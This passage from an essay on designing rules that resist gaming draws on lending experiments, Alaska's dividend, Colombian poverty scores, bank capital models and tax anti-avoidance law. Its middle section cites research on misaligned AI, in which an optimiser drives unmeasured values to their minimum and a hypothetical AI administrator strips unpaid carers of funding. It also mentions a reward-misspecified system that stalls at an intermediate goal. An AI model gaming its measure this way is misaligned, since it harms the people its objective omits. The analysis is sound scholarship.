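Most of this literature is theoretical. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe what they believe is the first real-world test of a rule built to resist gaming. They modeled the test on Kenyan lending apps, which base loan sizes on how applicants use their phones. The paper cites a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one such lender's formula and then took $30,000 in a day.

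The researchers put their own app on the phones of 1,557 adults in Nairobi. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead:

1. In control weeks, participants got a flat payment and the app recorded their normal behavior.
2. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen participants a price for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. Their response showed how costly that behavior was to change.
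3. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly chose whether each person faced an ordinary formula or a robust one, and whether they could see it.

Sending text messages was the easiest behavior to change, and making calls was about fourteen times as hard to change. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, presumably because somebody else has to act. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th.

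The robust formula builds these costs into the statistics. Take a single behavior *x*, such as the number of calls a person would normally make, and a formula that pays α + β*x*. An ordinary method chooses α and β so that the payment comes as close as possible to the right amount *y* in the undisturbed data. But in the researchers' model, where costs rise with the square of the change, a person with cost *c* responds to the formula by raising *x* by β/*c*. The robust method therefore minimizes the average of

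[*y* − α − β(*x* + β/*c*)]²

and so fits the behavior that people will show once they know the formula. If everyone had the same *c*, everyone would shift by the same amount, and the designer could subtract it. The errors come from differences in *c*, as with the advised and unadvised claimants above. To predict income, the ordinary formula deducted 0.395 shillings for each text sent, while the robust one deducted only 0.107. It cut the reward for outgoing calls, which are harder to manipulate, by much less.

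The researchers measured error as the typical gap (a root mean square) between what the app paid and what the person's true trait called for. Over all the traits together, the results were:

| | Ordinary formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could not see it | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants could see it | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23 percent. The robust formula, which is designed to anticipate manipulation, did 9.3 percent worse when published than the ordinary formula did when kept secret. It therefore avoided more than half of the damage from publication.

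The experiment was an easy test, though, because participants had only a few dollars at stake and no software to help them. Those who could not see the formula often changed their behavior in the wrong direction, a mistake an AI adviser might have prevented. Phone use also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, so the formulas predicted income poorly even when nobody was gaming them, with errors about as large as the average payout. For income alone, the robust formula's advantage could have been due to chance.

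Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a designer who waits for people to game a formula, refits it to the new data, and repeats. In their example, which they chose to show how large the damage can be, the designer was still switching between two bad formulas after 1,000 rounds. The squared error stayed above 1,000, compared with about 7 for the robust formula. Legislators who patch a tax rule every year may fall into a similar cycle, although, unlike this designer, they can draw on earlier rounds. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, includes a simulated designer who kept all the past data. That designer did much better, but needed about 1,000 rounds to come close to a stable formula.

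### Choosing facts by what they cost to change

Drafters can use manipulation cost to compare the facts on which a rule might depend. In a residence test, an outsider can sign a declaration for free and might get a utility bill in their name for a few dollars, but spending 183 nights a year in the country takes half their year. Someone who really lives there spends those nights at home anyway. The best facts are hard for outsiders to produce and require no extra effort from members. In the worked example, the line at 80 hurt true members because gaining each point was as hard for them as it was for outsiders.

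Few legislatures could run an experiment like the Kenyan one for every draft, but rougher estimates may be good enough. For the 2020 version, the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and local research staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses implied costs that were too low, but put the behaviors in roughly the right order (a correlation of 0.75). In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) built formulas from survey answers. The answers were poor. They implied that an extra text was about 70 percent as costly as an extra call, while the measured figure was 7 percent. The model still predicted that a published income formula based on the survey would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement available from the measured costs. For intelligence, the survey-based formula brought no improvement.

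Any such estimate can go out of date. AI is likely to lower the cost of keyboard work, such as drafting contracts, filing forms and sending messages. It should have less effect on the cost of being physically present, waiting for years, or getting an independent person to act. A law meant to last should therefore rely on facts that will still be expensive to change when searching for loopholes costs almost nothing.

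### Leaving a group off the list

All of this assumes that the drafters know whom they want to cover. They may also forget someone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem that bears on this. It concerns an AI system whose designers have told it about only some of the things they value. The model has four main assumptions:

- People value several things and would like more of each.
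- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another.
- The system's measure of success includes some of these things and omits at least one.
- The system keeps improving its measure as far as resources allow.

If the process converges, everything the measure omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted thing were still above its minimum, the system could take a little away from it, put the freed resources into something the measure includes, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged.

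A hypothetical fund spends $30 million a year on each of three equally large groups: elderly people, disabled people, and unpaid family carers. We assume that the value of the money to each group is the square root of the amount in millions, so extra money does less good the more a group already has. The total value is 3 × √30, or 16.4. A new law then requires an AI administrator to do as much good as possible for elderly and disabled people, but omits carers. The administrator moves all of the carers' money to the other two groups, which get $45 million each. The value to those two groups rises from 11.0 to 13.4, while the total value to all three falls from 16.4 to 13.4.

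A payer who wants to save money would obviously give the carers nothing. The theorem shows that a diligent administrator with no such wish would do the same.

The loss depends on how far the omitted thing can fall. If another law guaranteed the carers $25 million, the administrator could take only $5 million from them, and the total would hardly change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can exceed any limit if the omitted thing can fall low enough and if any change to the world, pushed far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. In their example, the designers of a content-recommendation system value four things but measure only two. True value rises at first and then falls, whichever two they measure. A legislature that judged a new scheme by its first year could easily miss the later fall.

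Naming every group may not be enough if the measure also rewards a step toward the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that earns a large reward for reaching its goal and must then wait a long time before it can earn another. Its designers mistakenly also give it a twentieth of that reward for standing at an intermediate point, so it does best by staying there forever. Fund managers who earned a small credit each year for money set aside for beneficiaries would have a similar reason never to pay the money out.

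Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the system to change anything outside its measure, so that every gain in the measure is a real gain. They concede that this is difficult when the set of things to protect is large and unknown. The legal equivalent would be a clause that nobody may end up worse off. The other is to revise the measure regularly to include whatever people care about most at the time. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. The system must also leave people free to make the revisions, and payers who can lobby may not do so.

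Real institutions differ from the model in several ways, most of which help people whom a list omits. In the example, the administrator could take the carers' money without hurting anyone on the list. In practice, many carers live with the elderly or disabled relatives they look after and share what they have, so taking the carers' money could hurt those relatives too. Officials also rarely pursue one measure to its limit, partly because finding every saving takes effort.

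Courts and other laws provide further protection. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system's goals with drafting a contract, which can never cover every situation. When a contract has a gap, a court can often fill it from general law. A court could do the same for a beneficiary rule, though judges may hesitate to add a whole group that the legislature left out.

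People whom a law leaves out can also protest, and legislators can then add them. That protection is weaker if beneficiaries lose political influence. It is also slow, because a legislature might revise a list once a year, while an AI administrator could move money every day. A law could partly make up for this delay by limiting how much of any group's money an administrator may move between revisions.

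## How bright-line rules have held up in benefits, employment and banking

Governments have used bright-line rules in benefits, labor law and bank regulation for decades, and economists have measured how people respond. Kaplow argued that such rules are cheap to apply and easy to understand. They also protect claimants. If an office gets someone's date of birth wrong, that person can often prove the error with one document. An official under pressure to save money also has few grounds for refusing someone who clearly meets the rule, but would have many under a test such as "genuine need".

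### Who counts as an Alaskan

Alaska has paid most of its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and this is probably the existing program most similar to the invented AI law. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral income into an investment fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose earnings pay for the dividend. More than 600,000 of roughly 740,000 residents receive it, according to Fortune (2025).

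The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements* turn the entitlement into a checklist. To get the 2024 dividend, an applicant had to meet these conditions:

- They were a resident of Alaska for all of 2023.
- On the day they applied, they intended to remain one indefinitely.
- Since the end of 2022 they had not claimed residence in another state or country, or obtained a benefit by doing so.
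- They did not receive a felony sentence or spend time in prison for a felony in 2023. (Time in jail for a misdemeanor also disqualified people with certain earlier convictions.)
- They were away for no more than 180 days, unless they had a reason on the official list.
- They spent at least 72 consecutive hours in Alaska at some point in 2022 or 2023.

Under the division's *Absence Guidelines*, the day someone leaves counts as a day in Alaska, and the day they return counts as a day away. The guidelines list sixteen reasons for a longer absence, including full-time study, military service, medical treatment, a seat in Congress and training for the US Olympic team.

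The intention to stay is a standard, since counting days can't establish it. If someone has been away for more than 180 days in each of the past five years, the division presumes that they have left for good. They can rebut this only with clear and convincing evidence that they spent at least 30 days in Alaska over those years and are still residents. Officials then weigh everything relevant, such as whether the person keeps a home there and where they vote. Most claims probably don't require this review. In 2019 the division received 667,484 valid applications and found 633,243 people eligible, about 95 percent, according to its *2019 Annual Report*.

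The fixed lines still produce hard cases. The US Army posted Richard Heller to Alaska in June 2005. He registered to vote there, got an Alaskan driver's license and changed his military records, but within two months the Army sent him to Iraq, where he served for sixteen months. Soldiers may count time away on active duty only if they lived in Alaska for the six months immediately before leaving, and Heller had been there for 59 days at most. One of the division's refusals put his arrival a year too late and wrongly stated that he had no Alaskan license or voter registration. He was able to correct these mistakes because they concerned dates and documents, but he still lost because he did not meet the six-month requirement. In *Heller v. State of Alaska, Department of Revenue*, the state's supreme court reasoned that a cash payment that people can spend anywhere is an attractive target for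 "passers-through", and that six months' presence helps to show a real wish to stay, although Heller had come back to Alaska without meeting that requirement.

Cases like this lead to requests for exceptions. In 2011 a naval officer, Tiko Crofoot, complained to legislators that the division had refused him a dividend after the Navy stationed him elsewhere for more than ten years. State representative Eric Feige's *Sponsor Statement* for a bill to change the absence rules describes his case. LegiPlex's *Pfd Eligibility; Pilot Allowable Absence* summarizes another bill, introduced in February 2026, on absences by pilots.

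The Alaskan rule has held up well, but it has not had a severe test. To qualify honestly, an outsider would have to spend about half of every year in Alaska for a payment that was $1,000 in 2025. If the state paid enough to live on, people would try much harder to qualify under the same 180-day rule, because the benefit *b* in the last section's arithmetic would be many times larger.

### A stable class and a shrinking payment

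Alaska's legislature originally chose a rule that would have been even harder to get around. A 1980 statute would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state, so someone who had lived there throughout would have received $1,050. A newcomer could not have bought a larger share, because nobody can change the date they arrived.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down by eight votes to one in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). The state had argued that the graded payments would encourage people to stay, encourage residents to support prudent management of the fund, and reward past contributions. Its second argument was that if everyone got an equal share of a fund that more and more people would join, residents might press for quick returns from risky investments. The court replied that, even if this were true, paying people extra for the 21 years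 before the law existed could not serve either of the first two aims. It held that the third aim was not legitimate, since a state that could reward past contributions with cash could also use length of residence to set university tuition or decide who gets civil service jobs.

The court distinguished Alaska's graded dividend from a waiting period, which can help establish whether a newcomer is really a resident and then treats all residents alike. Alaska's court later upheld the six-month rule in Heller's case as a test of real residence. The graded dividend, however, permanently ranked people whom the state already accepted as residents. Courts can therefore bar a legislature from using a fact even when it is nearly impossible to manipulate.

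Alaska then paid everyone the same amount. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula that the legislature put into law:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over the last five years) ÷ (number of eligible people)

Twenty-one percent of five years' income is roughly one average year's income, and the formula pays out half of that. A fund that earned a steady $4 billion a year would pay 600,000 people $3,500 each.

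Legislators followed the formula for over three decades. In 2016 they approved a transfer of about $1.362 billion, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what they had expected. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the dividend statute to move the money automatically. They lost because Alaska's constitution forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a special purpose, and the court held that the amendment exempted only money going into the fund. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year, which a governor can veto.

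The formula is still in the statute, but legislators now set the amount in the budget. Fortune reports that the formula would have produced about $3,800 in 2025, when residents got $1,000. Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, reports that the $1,000 payment was the lowest ever after inflation. In 2026, according to KSTK (2026), negotiators agreed on another $1,000, plus $200 because the war between the US and Iran had raised the state's oil revenue. Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the formula would have paid about $3,900 that year, and that residents together received about $1.8 billion less than it provides. Defenders of the cuts can answer that the money pays for public services in a state with no income tax.

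Politicians cut the dividend by almost three-quarters without removing anyone from the beneficiary class. This was probably easier than narrowing the class. People who lose a payment that their neighbors still get will notice, and may have an equal protection claim, as the newcomers did in 1982. A cut that applies equally to everyone gives nobody that complaint. The invented AI law guards against such a cut on paper by naming a sum of $1,000 a month, but in a state with a constitution like Alaska's, that sum might also depend on the yearly budget.

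### Crossing a line and misreporting a position

People can respond to a bright-line rule by changing their circumstances, as when an outsider really does move to Alaska, or by misreporting them. In 2025 an applicant known as B.D. sought an Alaskan dividend although, according to the state's dividend division, she had moved away, voted in another state and drawn benefits that required her to live there (Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of B.D.*).

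The difference matters because the remedies in the last section mainly discourage crossing the line. Those remedies were to base the rule on a fact that is hard to change and to avoid a sudden jump in the payment at the line. They do little about misreporting, which depends on who measures the fact and whether anyone checks.

Colombia's poverty score is a well-documented case of misreporting. In the early 1990s the government decided to direct social spending to the poor, using a system called SISBEN. Interviewers surveyed households, and a formula turned their answers into a score from 0 to 100. Health insurance and other benefits depended on this score, and many programs in urban areas set the cutoff at 47. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, counted the households at each score in each year. Because poverty varies gradually across a population,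 about as many households should score just above the cutoff as just below it. In the early years they did. After the government released the formula to local officials in 1997, the counts broke sharply at the cutoff, with far more households just on the eligible side than just on the other.

Some households may have hidden possessions from the interviewers, but the timing suggests that officials were responsible. They had received the formula by then, and the break was larger where the race for mayor was closer. Local politicians had also been using the survey before they knew the formula, by holding more interviews around elections. Once they knew it, some households had their scores lowered. A mayor who does this gains a vote and risks little. The count doesn't show how many of these households were nearly poor and how many were comfortable, so it is better evidence of manipulation than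 of how much money was misdirected.

Claimants can also manipulate their scores themselves, as households near the cutoff of a similar program in the country of Georgia appear to have done. In Colombia, though, households didn't need to understand the formula. If governments kept such formulas secret, an honest family could not check its own score. It may be better to publish the formula and take control of the interviews away from people who are running for office.

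French labor law applies a bright line to the payer, the employer. A firm with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow a special procedure for collective dismissals. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garricano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied all French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that they clustered at 49 employees, just below the line, with a steep drop in the number of firms after that.

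They used the shape of this cluster to estimate what the rules cost. The number of firms normally falls with size along a smooth, predictable curve. In their model, a manager who could profitably run a firm of 55 people compares that profit with what the firm would earn by stopping at 49 and avoiding the duties. The more expensive the duties are, the further above 50 the gap in the curve extends. The rules also lower the whole curve for larger firms, which comply but hire fewer people. Garicano and his co-authors concluded that the duties cost firms the same amount as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of national output if wages cannot easily fall, and 1.3 percent if they can. Most of the loss comes from jobs that firms don't create, and workers bear more of it than anyone else.

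These estimates assume that the firms clustered just below the threshold really stay small. But Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues argued in a 2022 note for the Institut des politiques publiques, a Paris research institute, that much of the cluster comes from underreporting, because it is prominent in the headcounts firms declare on their tax returns and much weaker in payroll records. If they are right, the economic loss is smaller than Garicano and his co-authors estimated, because many of the missing jobs exist. But employees of a firm that has 55 workers and declares 49 still go without a works council.

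Under a French law of 2019, many of the duties that begin at 50 employees apply only after a firm has had at least 50 for five consecutive years. This gives a growing firm less reason to stop hiring at 49, but it leaves room for misreporting and carefully timed hiring. One year below 50 restarts the count, so a firm may need to use either tactic only once every five years to avoid those duties.

### Banks that measured their own risk

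Bank regulators have tried fixed lines and then a more flexible system that relied on the banks' own measurements. A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under an international agreement reached in Basel in 1988, the minimum was

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

The agreement set the weights in advance, at 100 percent for a loan to a private company. A bank that lent €100 million to a company therefore needed €8 million of capital, whether the company was sound or close to failure. Riskier loans paid more interest, so banks had a reason to sell their safe loans and keep the risky ones. A promise to lend within a year required no capital, so banks wrote promises that lasted 364 days and then renewed them. This lawful form of crossing is called regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity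 so that a lighter rule applies while the economic reality stays the same.

The second Basel agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to remove the incentive by tying the weights to risk. Banks with approved statistical models could estimate how likely each borrower was to default, which helped to set the weight. If the model halved the weight on the €100 million loan, the bank needed only €4 million of capital. This solved the problem of crossing but gave banks an opportunity to misreport the risk of their loans.

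Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied how German banks used the new system. The banks moved their loans to it in stages, so the researchers could compare loans whose weights came from a model with loans that still had the old weights. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In the 2014 working-paper version, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted, which is a large error when only a few percent of company loans default in an ordinary year. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, although their risk weights were significantly lower.

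The working paper also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the models. A loan officer who believed that a borrower was unusually safe would have had no reason to charge more, so it seems that the banks knew the risk when they set the interest rate and reported a lower risk to the regulator. They could have underestimated the risk innocently, because they had built their models in good years before the financial crisis of 2008, but that would not explain the higher interest.

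Large banks gained at the expense of small ones, presumably because a model costs about the same to build whether a bank makes a thousand loans or a million. The advised and unadvised claimants in the last section differed in the same way.

In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Behn and colleagues argued that simpler, more transparent rules would improve stability more than further refinements would. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, reviewed the later research and again favored simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to everything a bank owns or has lent, without risk weights. Under the international minimum of 3 percent, a bank with €1 trillion of assets must hold at least €30 billion, whatever its models predict. Used alone, a leverage ratio would repeat the fault of the 1988 rules more severely,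 because the safest government bond would need as much capital as the riskiest loan.

Regulators have therefore kept both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted rule, and a bank must satisfy each. A further limit stops a bank from using its own models to bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. The bank can still understate its risks, but only down to that limit, which doesn't depend on its own estimates. Drafters could do the same elsewhere. For instance, a company might work out its own AI revenue but owe at least a minimum based on something outsiders can measure, such as the electricity its data centers use.

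### Who holds the ruler

In all of these cases, the person who recorded the decisive fact had something to gain from getting it wrong:

| Rule | Decisive fact | Who records it | What a false record brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Days in the state, ties elsewhere | The applicant | A yearly payment |
| Colombia's programs | Poverty score | Local officials | Votes |
| French labor law | Number of employees | The employer | Fewer duties |
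| Bank capital after 2007 | Likelihood of default | The bank | Lower capital |

Alaska's rules have perhaps held up best because others also record the facts the state needs. An election office in another state has no stake in the dividend, and voters register there for reasons unrelated to it. French payroll records are useful for the same reason. A bank's opinion of a borrower is much harder to check, because a default rate becomes visible only after years of lending, and even then the bank can blame bad luck.

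Outside records contain errors too, as Heller found when the division's letter misstated his record. A rule that relies on these records should let the claimant see and correct them. The Alaskan division made a change of this kind in September 2026, when it created a form for people who had lost dividends because of convictions that courts later overturned (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount*).

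Misreporting is often evasion, and crossing is usually avoidance, but what the banks did was not clearly either. Supervisors had approved their models, and a model involves many defensible choices about data and method. A bank that made every choice in its own favor could report a false total without telling an identifiable lie. The same can happen under any rule that depends on the payer's own estimate.

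### Why fixed rules grow

Even if the drafters find a good line and an honest person to measure it, optimizers will look for arrangements that the line misses, and legislators will have to decide whether to patch each one. The legal scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that a tax system made only of fixed rules becomes more complex than one that also contains standards.

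Kaplow pointed out that precise rules are worth writing for common cases and wasteful for rare ones. Weisbach observed that in tax law, how common a case is depends on how the law treats it. Suppose ten companies sign an unusual kind of contract in a year, and the tax rules happen to undercharge each of them by $1 million. Drafters following Kaplow would ignore it, since $10 million is too little to justify a chapter of legislation. But advisers will find the contract and sell it, and a few years later there may be ten thousand such contracts. Drafters who rely on rules alone must therefore get even the rare cases right, which means writing provisions for transactions that hardly anyone would otherwise make. Every new provision also has boundaries that somebody can exploit.

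A standard can interrupt this. If a court may disregard a contract whose main attraction is that the rule undertaxes it, advisers have less reason to sell it and the contract stays rare. The drafters can then leave their simple rule alone, even though they know it gives the wrong result in some unusual cases. Weisbach's standard therefore has much of its effect without anyone applying it, and most taxpayers can go on using the simple rule.

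Others think this underrates the harm of not knowing what the law requires. *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article about the US tax authority's uneven treatment of similar financial contracts, concedes that clear lines almost always invite new tax planning but still prefers them. When officials issue warnings about suspicious transactions instead of writing regulations, legitimate taxpayers face uncertainty, while enforcement against the worst abuses is often weak. On this view, a long rulebook can be the less burdensome option, because taxpayers can read it to find out what the law requires.

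Long rules can also look more complex than they are. Cauble (2019) criticizes politicians for judging tax law by superficial signs such as the number of tax brackets. Looking up a rate in a table of seven brackets is hardly more work than in a table of three, but a court could spend months deciding what a one-sentence rule means by "genuine" residence. Someone who stayed in Alaska all year can ignore the state's sixteen reasons for absence, and a student needs to read only one or two.

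Weisbach's argument leaves out another reason for the Alaskan list. Legislators have relaxed the absence rules for people with a good claim whom a simple line excluded. In 2003, for example, they allowed soldiers more days away, partly out of gratitude for their service. That amendment would still have been needed under an anti-abuse standard, which only takes benefits away from people who satisfy the wording of a rule. A hardship clause, which the Dutch legislators largely left out, might have made it unnecessary.

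Kaplow's arithmetic already left more room for a standard for payers than for recipients, and payers can also bear uncertainty better. A company that doesn't know whether it owes $120 million can hire lawyers and set the money aside until a court decides, but someone who lives on $1,000 a month can't wait two years to learn whether they are a resident. Payers also have the most to gain from unusual structures, so rare transactions are more likely to become common among them. An anti-abuse standard for payers still depends on courts that can tell abusive arrangements from merely unusual ones.

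## Purposive anti-avoidance tests in tax law, step by step

Tax courts have been trying to distinguish abusive arrangements from merely unusual ones for about ninety years. When an arrangement fits the wording of a tax rule, a judge asks whether the rule was meant for arrangements of that kind. Countries have developed different procedures for answering that question, so an arrangement can pass one country's test and fail another's.

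### A company that lasted six days

The American cases begin with Evelyn Gregory, who owned all of United Mortgage Corporation. It held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities, and by 1928 it could have sold them at a large profit. As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934) explains, United Mortgage would then have owed tax on the gain, and Gregory would have owed a further tax on the dividend that brought her the money. So she took a longer route:

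1. On September 18, 1928, she set up a new company, Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
3. On September 24 she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares, its only asset.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Under the Revenue Act of 1928, shareholders owed no tax on shares they received under a plan of "reorganization", which the act defined to include any transfer of part of a company's assets to a second company that the first company's shareholders controlled immediately afterward. Step 2 fitted this definition exactly, so Gregory treated the Averill shares as tax-free and reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88 on the final sale. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue ignored Averill and taxed her as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend of the full amount.

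Gregory initially won before the Board of Tax Appeals in *Gregory v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. The Board saw no difference between Averill and innumerable other companies. It held that, without fraud or something similarly compelling, Congress had not let the Commissioner decide which companies to ignore.

Judge Learned Hand reversed this ruling for the appeals court. He agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that wanting to save tax does not disqualify a transaction. But he wrote that the meaning of a sentence can be more than that of its words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganizations so that tax would not get in the way when businesses divided or combined, and Averill never did any business. In 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, setting Gregory's motive aside and asking whether she had done "the thing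 which the statute intended".

Hand and the Commissioner reached the same tax bill by different reasoning. The Commissioner treated the steps as if they had never happened. Hand accepted that every step was real and that Averill was a genuine company, but denied that the result was a "reorganization". Later tests still divide roughly this way, with some changing how the court views the facts and others how it reads the rule.

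### An invented shelter

An invented company, Harbor, has $100 million of profit that it wants to protect from tax. It pays a promoter $1 million and buys two currency contracts, one of which gains whatever the other loses. Once the exchange rate has moved far enough, Harbor closes the losing contract and claims a $100 million loss. It passes the winning contract to an affiliate that owes no tax on the gain. A small side bet in the contracts might earn Harbor $50,000.

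Before tax, Harbor will lose at least $950,000. But at a tax rate of 21 percent, the paper loss saves it $21 million. In this example, the detailed tax rules allow every step.

### Merging the steps

American judges developed the step transaction doctrine to deal with plans like this. The court looks at a series of steps, decides whether they belong together, and then applies the ordinary tax rules to the combined transaction. It can use any of three tests to decide whether they belong together:

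- Binding commitment: when the taxpayer took the first step, did a contract already require the later ones?
- Mutual interdependence: would the first step have been pointless without the others?
- End result: did the taxpayer plan from the start to reach the final position by these steps?

The first test is the narrowest and the last is the broadest. No general rule tells a court which one to use.

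*Helvering v. Elkhorn Coal Co* (1938), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, is an early example. A coal company wanted to transfer its mines to another company tax-free, but the exemption required it to transfer substantially all its assets. So it first moved its other assets into a new company, leaving itself only the mines. The Board of Tax Appeals found that the plan existed before the first transfer but still allowed the exemption. The appeals court looked at the plan as a whole and refused the exemption.

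Harbor would lose under the end-result test, and probably under the interdependence test, because nobody buys a pair of offsetting contracts for its own sake. Once the court merges the steps, the gain offsets the loss. Harbor might win under the binding-commitment test if it never signed a promise to pass on the winning contract. The doctrine lets a court combine or ignore steps, but not invent them. If a promoter found a single contract that produced the whole loss, the court would have nothing to merge.

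### Economic substance

A transaction has economic substance if it really changes someone's economic position, apart from the tax saved. American courts developed a doctrine on this after Gregory's case, and in 2010 Congress put it into the tax code as section 7701(o). Some courts had let taxpayers win by showing either a real economic change or a real business purpose. The statute requires both, and a court applies it in this order:

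1. Is the economic substance doctrine relevant to the transaction?
2. Does the transaction meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax?
3. Does the taxpayer have a substantial purpose for it, apart from that effect?

If the doctrine is relevant and the answer to either of the other questions is no, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit.

A taxpayer can rely on a possible profit only if its expected present value before tax is substantial compared with the present value of the expected tax benefit. Fees are subtracted when calculating the profit, and Harbor expects a loss after fees. Even if the promoter charged nothing, the $50,000 profit would be about a quarter of one percent of the $21 million in tax. Congress did not set a percentage for "substantial", so a shelter with a pre-tax profit of $2 million would be harder to judge.

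The question of relevance matters because, without it, courts could deny tax benefits that Congress intended. Congress often uses the tax code to pay people to do things that would otherwise lose money, such as building low-income housing. A developer who builds only for the tax credit could fail both of the later questions while doing exactly what Congress wanted. The congressional staff's explanation of the 2010 law says that courts should leave such benefits alone. It says the same about some ordinary choices that companies make for tax reasons, such as borrowing money instead of issuing shares.

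The statute does not define relevance. Courts must decide it as if Congress had never passed the section, and judges have disagreed about whether relevance is a separate question. If it is, courts must first judge what Congress intended, even though the test seems to depend on measurable profit.

### Ramsay: reading the rule and the facts together

The British approach takes its name from *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1981. Ramsay, a farming company with a taxable gain, bought a scheme much like Harbor's. It made two equal loans to a company it had acquired, with the right to lower the interest on one and raise it on the other. The second loan became more valuable, and Ramsay sold it for a supposedly tax-free profit. Its shares in the borrower lost about as much value, and Ramsay claimed that loss. The Lords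 looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real gain or loss.

For two decades lawyers argued over whether this was a special rule about artificial steps. The House of Lords settled on ordinary interpretation in two stages in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* (2004). The court first reads the provision in light of its purpose to determine what kind of transaction it covers. It then asks whether the actual transaction, viewed realistically, fits that description.

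The taxpayer won that case. A Barclays company had bought a gas pipeline, leased it back to the seller and claimed the tax allowance for buying equipment. Most of the money went around in a circle, but the Lords read the allowance as depending on what the buyer spent, and the buyer had spent the money.

So Harbor's result would depend on what "loss" means in the provision it relies on. If it means a real commercial loss, Harbor has none. If it means an amount calculated by a fixed formula, a court might conclude that Parliament intended only the formula to apply.

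Scheme designers have tried adding a real risk that the last step will fail, so that the steps no longer look like one plan. Under an earlier British case, *Craven v White*, steps counted as a single series if there was "no practical likelihood" that they would not happen as planned. But in another case decided the same day as Barclays, the Lords ignored a risk that the parties had added for no commercial reason.

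In 2021 the UK Supreme Court applied the same approach to a form of payer exit. Whoever is entitled to possession of an empty commercial building owes a local tax on it. Some owners had leased their buildings to shell companies with no assets and then had the shells dissolved or wound up. The court let the local councils pursue the owners. It reasoned that the tax was meant to encourage people to bring empty buildings back into use, so the person liable had to be someone with the practical power to do that.

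### The British double reasonableness test

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is a statute that lets tax authorities and courts cancel the benefit of an arrangement that obeys the wording of tax law but abuses its purpose. The UK passed one in 2013. A court first asks whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of the arrangement, regardless of what the taxpayer claims to have intended. Elliffe's *Legal Perspectives on the Enactment and Interpretation of General Anti-Avoidance Tax Laws* quotes the legal scholar Judith Freedman's explanation that a well-advised taxpayer can almost always construct a commercial purpose alongside the tax one.

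The court then asks whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action under the tax rules in question. Lawyers call this "double reasonableness". Even if the judge thinks the arrangement is unreasonable, the taxpayer wins if a reasonable person could disagree.

The answer depends in particular on whether the result fits the policy of the rules, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules. A tax loss far larger than the economic loss is evidence of abuse, unless lawmakers expected that result. An established practice that the tax authority has accepted is evidence against it. The authority has to prove abuse, and an independent panel first gives an opinion that the court must take into account.

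It is hard to imagine a reasonable defense of Harbor. The test mainly protects arrangements on which informed people are divided.

### Canada's three questions

Canada passed its GAAR in 1988 after years of patching its tax rules. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) describes how the increasingly convoluted rules had created new loopholes. In the 1985–86 financial year, corporate taxes brought in $1.2 billion less than forecast, and officials blamed the shortfall largely on companies' unexpected use of past losses.

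The Canadian test has three questions:

1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Was there an avoidance transaction?
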